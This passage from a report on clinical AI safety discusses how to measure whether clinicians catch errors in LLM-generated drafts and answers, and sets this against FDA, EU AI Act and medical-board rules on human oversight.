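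But every note in the sample had at least one edit, so the study doesn't show how many drafts clinicians signed unchanged. In Biro's test, the drafts signed unchanged included many with serious errors. Guo and colleagues also compared the drafts only with the final notes, not with the visits. Changing "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy" may correct an error or just add detail, and the comparison would miss any error that stayed in both versions.

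A team can estimate the share of draft errors that clinicians catch by having reviewers check a random sample of drafts, edited or not, against the record or the recording of the visit. If the reviewers find 15 errors in the drafts and 10 remain in the signed notes, clinicians caught a third. With only 15 errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 58%, so the team would need to pool several months of reviews to narrow it.

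### Sampling the outputs nobody flagged

Reviewing flagged outputs shows what share of the detector's flags are correct (its positive predictive value), but not which errors it missed. Users report some of the missed errors, but only the ones they notice. To estimate the rest, the team has to draw a random sample of unflagged outputs and check them thoroughly.

If a sample of n outputs contains no errors, the error rate is below about 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence (the rule of three). For example, if 300 outputs contain no errors, the rate is below about 1%. This is because, if 1% of outputs were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049).

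Even if the error rate is below 1%, a product that answers a million questions a month could give up to 10,000 wrong answers in that time. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% requires reviewing 3,000 outputs and finding no errors, which would take 250 hours at five minutes per output.

The rule also assumes that reviewers catch every error in the sample. If they catch only a share d, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × d). The physicians in Biro's test caught a third of the errors. Reviewers with that detection rate could find no errors in 300 outputs even if the true error rate were almost 3%. Reviewers need enough time and access to the sources while they check, and preferably a second reviewer who works separately.

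Reviewers can also use the sample to estimate the detector's sensitivity in use. In the example from the first section, 4% of all claims are wrong and flagged, and 86.5% are unflagged. If reviewers find three errors in 300 unflagged claims, about 0.9% of all claims are wrong and unflagged, so the detector's sensitivity is about 82%. Because this estimate is based on only three errors, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 62% to 96%.

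If a team sampled every type of output at the same rate, reviewers would spend most of their time on harmless text. The team could instead review 300 drug doses and 300 other claims each quarter, then weight the results by how common each type is. It should repeat the review after any change to the underlying model. According to Arnold & Porter, FDA's discussion paper lists regular clinician review of samples as an option for monitoring. FDA also asks in the paper how manufacturers should detect changes another company makes to the model their product runs on.

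AHRQ warns of deskilling, in which people who rely on automation gradually lose the ability to do a task alone. A catch rate measured at release may therefore overstate the share of errors clinicians catch two years later, even if the product stays the same. Repeating the simulation each year with new errors would test for this decline.

### When to retire a flag

A team can agree before release to retire a type of flag if any of these conditions holds:

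- Its PPV has fallen so far that checking it costs more than the errors are worth.
- Clinicians leave just as many errors in the text with the flag as without it.
- The product can now fix the problem itself, as with a paper identifier that a program can look up.
- Another check already catches the same errors.

The rule for showing a flag, p × g × H > c, gives a cutoff for the first condition. Suppose a flag takes two minutes to check, raises the chance of catching the error by 0.4 and is right only 3% of the time. It is worth showing only if preventing the error is worth more than 2 ÷ (0.03 × 0.4), or about 167 minutes of a clinician's time. A flag on a blood thinner's dose may well meet that cutoff, unlike one on a missing page number, but the team should still try to make the detector more precise.

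To check the second condition, the team can hide the flag on a random share of outputs and have reviewers count the errors that remain in the signed text. This is reasonable for minor errors, but it is better to test dangerous ones in the simulation, because hiding the flag in real use would withhold a warning that may work.

A low opening rate does not by itself justify removing a flag. Readers may ignore the flag because it is usually wrong, or because it is a small grey mark that is easy to miss. Reviewing a sample of the ignored flags shows which is true. If most of them marked real errors, the flag needs a better design. When the team retires a flag, it should keep the detector running silently for a few months so that the flag can be restored if errors become more common.

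### Planting errors in live work

The most direct way to measure vigilance is to plant errors in real work. Airport X-ray machines similarly add images of weapons to scans of real bags, and the screener learns straight afterwards that the image was a test. In a clinic, planted errors would show how clinicians read on a busy night with real patients, which no simulation fully reproduces. They would also make errors seem more common, which might counteract the low-prevalence effect.

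The main objection to planting errors is that clinicians would miss most of them. If a product plants 1,000 errors a month and clinicians catch a third, it has to withdraw the other 667 before they affect a patient. A withdrawal step that failed once in 1,000 times would let one through about every six weeks. It also couldn't cancel a dose that the physician had already ordered from a nurse by phone.

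Planted errors also take up clinicians' limited attention. Clinicians who know about them may dismiss a real error as a test, and those who don't know may reasonably feel deceived when they find out.

For doses, diagnoses and anything else that could reach a patient, the risk seems too high when a team can approximate the measurement in other ways. It could ask each clinician to review two outputs a month from closed cases, some with seeded errors. A hundred clinicians would provide 200 readings a month without endangering anyone. The clinicians would know it was a test and probably read more carefully, so their catch rate would overestimate the rate in routine work.

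### FDA's criterion of independent review

In the United States, decision-support software for health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four criteria that Congress set in 2016. It must not analyze medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, such as patient records, guidelines and drug labels, and it must support a professional's decision. Finally, the developer must intend professionals to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

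FDA revised its guidance on these criteria in January 2026. The agency says automation bias can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice or fail to act because no prompt appeared. It advises developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first, avoid overloading the reader, and show what is unknown about the patient, as the apixaban flag does by displaying "weight not recorded".

FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Software that triggers a sepsis or stroke alarm therefore remains a device. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA presentation, that FDA used to consider time-criticality under the third criterion also. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised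 clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that FDA still has not defined which decisions are time-critical.

The measurements suggest that lack of time is a problem well beyond emergencies. The levofloxacin question is not an emergency, but the physician has about a minute for it. Checking every citation an average OpenEvidence user receives would take about 22 hours a month. FDA excludes urgent decisions because nobody has time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that reason would apply to much of this ordinary use too.

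In the first trial by Qazi and colleagues, wrong advice lowered physicians' scores even though they had ample time and standard references. The criterion concerns whether the software is intended to enable review, so a product could meet it with well-organized sources that almost nobody opens.

The basis for an LLM's recommendation may also be unclear. Ashoo notes that the model generates its own explanation, which may not accurately describe how it reached the answer. A physician who reviews that explanation may be judging a plausible argument written to fit the conclusion. A passage from the cited drug label is more useful to review, because she can check the recommendation against it regardless of how the model reached its answer.

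The FDA adds that developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether they meet the criterion. A simulation with seeded errors would be a demanding version of that testing, because it measures whether users find a bad recommendation when they can review its basis.

These questions are still open for LLM products. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. According to Arnold & Porter, the discussion paper also includes questions about products used by generalists instead of specialists. This matters for review because clinicians often use OpenEvidence for questions outside their specialty.

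### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. The system must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is generally high-risk if European device law requires an outside body to assess it.

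These obligations do not apply yet because the EU amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. National Law Review includes medical devices in the second group, so the August 2028 date applies to most of the regulated products discussed here.

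Awareness of automation bias does not seem to prevent it. The physicians in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues had trained in evaluating AI output critically, but wrong recommendations still misled them. A provider that met the awareness requirement with a training module and a line of warning text might therefore reduce the bias very little.

Article 14's requirement that people be able to oversee a system effectively is potentially a much stronger standard, but it does not set the share of errors they must catch. If clinicians catch a third of a product's errors, a regulator could call the oversight ineffective because most errors get through, or effective because clinicians are free to reject any output. A provider that has tested its product with deliberately inserted errors could at least show how much its design improves on unaided review.

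### The medical boards' rule

State medical boards license and discipline US physicians. In April 2024 their national federation, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, a policy that makes the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any resulting harm. Under the policy, physicians who follow AI advice should be able to give a reason, and those who depart from it should document why. They must also review AI-written records for accuracy. Failing to apply human judgment to an AI output violates their professional duties.

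Ashoo contrasts this policy with the finding that junior clinicians caught 15.8% of hallucinations. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong. A physician who asks 39.5 questions a month and catches a third of the errors, as in Biro's test, would accept about 16 wrong answers a year and be accountable for each.

Accountability may still be useful because it gives physicians a reason to check the AI's answers. But it doesn't give them more time to check, and documenting how they used each answer would leave them with even less. Requiring them to document disagreement could also make accepting the advice quicker than rejecting it.

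Asking clinicians for a reason doesn't reliably expose an error either. The physician who orders the wrong levofloxacin dose can say that the answer cited the drug label, and she would discover the error only by opening the label.

FSMB does assign some of the work to hospitals and developers. It recommends that hospitals give physicians performance reports on AI tools and regularly review how well the tools work. It also wants developers to make tools that boards can audit. In 2026, it formed a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines for the boards, with particular emphasis on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision (FSMB, 2026).

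*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare provider groups are lobbying FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. For errors in the product itself, the numbers support this argument. If 5% of answers were wrong, one physician would receive about two wrong answers a month and might notice one of them, which is far too few to detect that an update had made doses less reliable, whereas a vendor can review 300 doses after every update.
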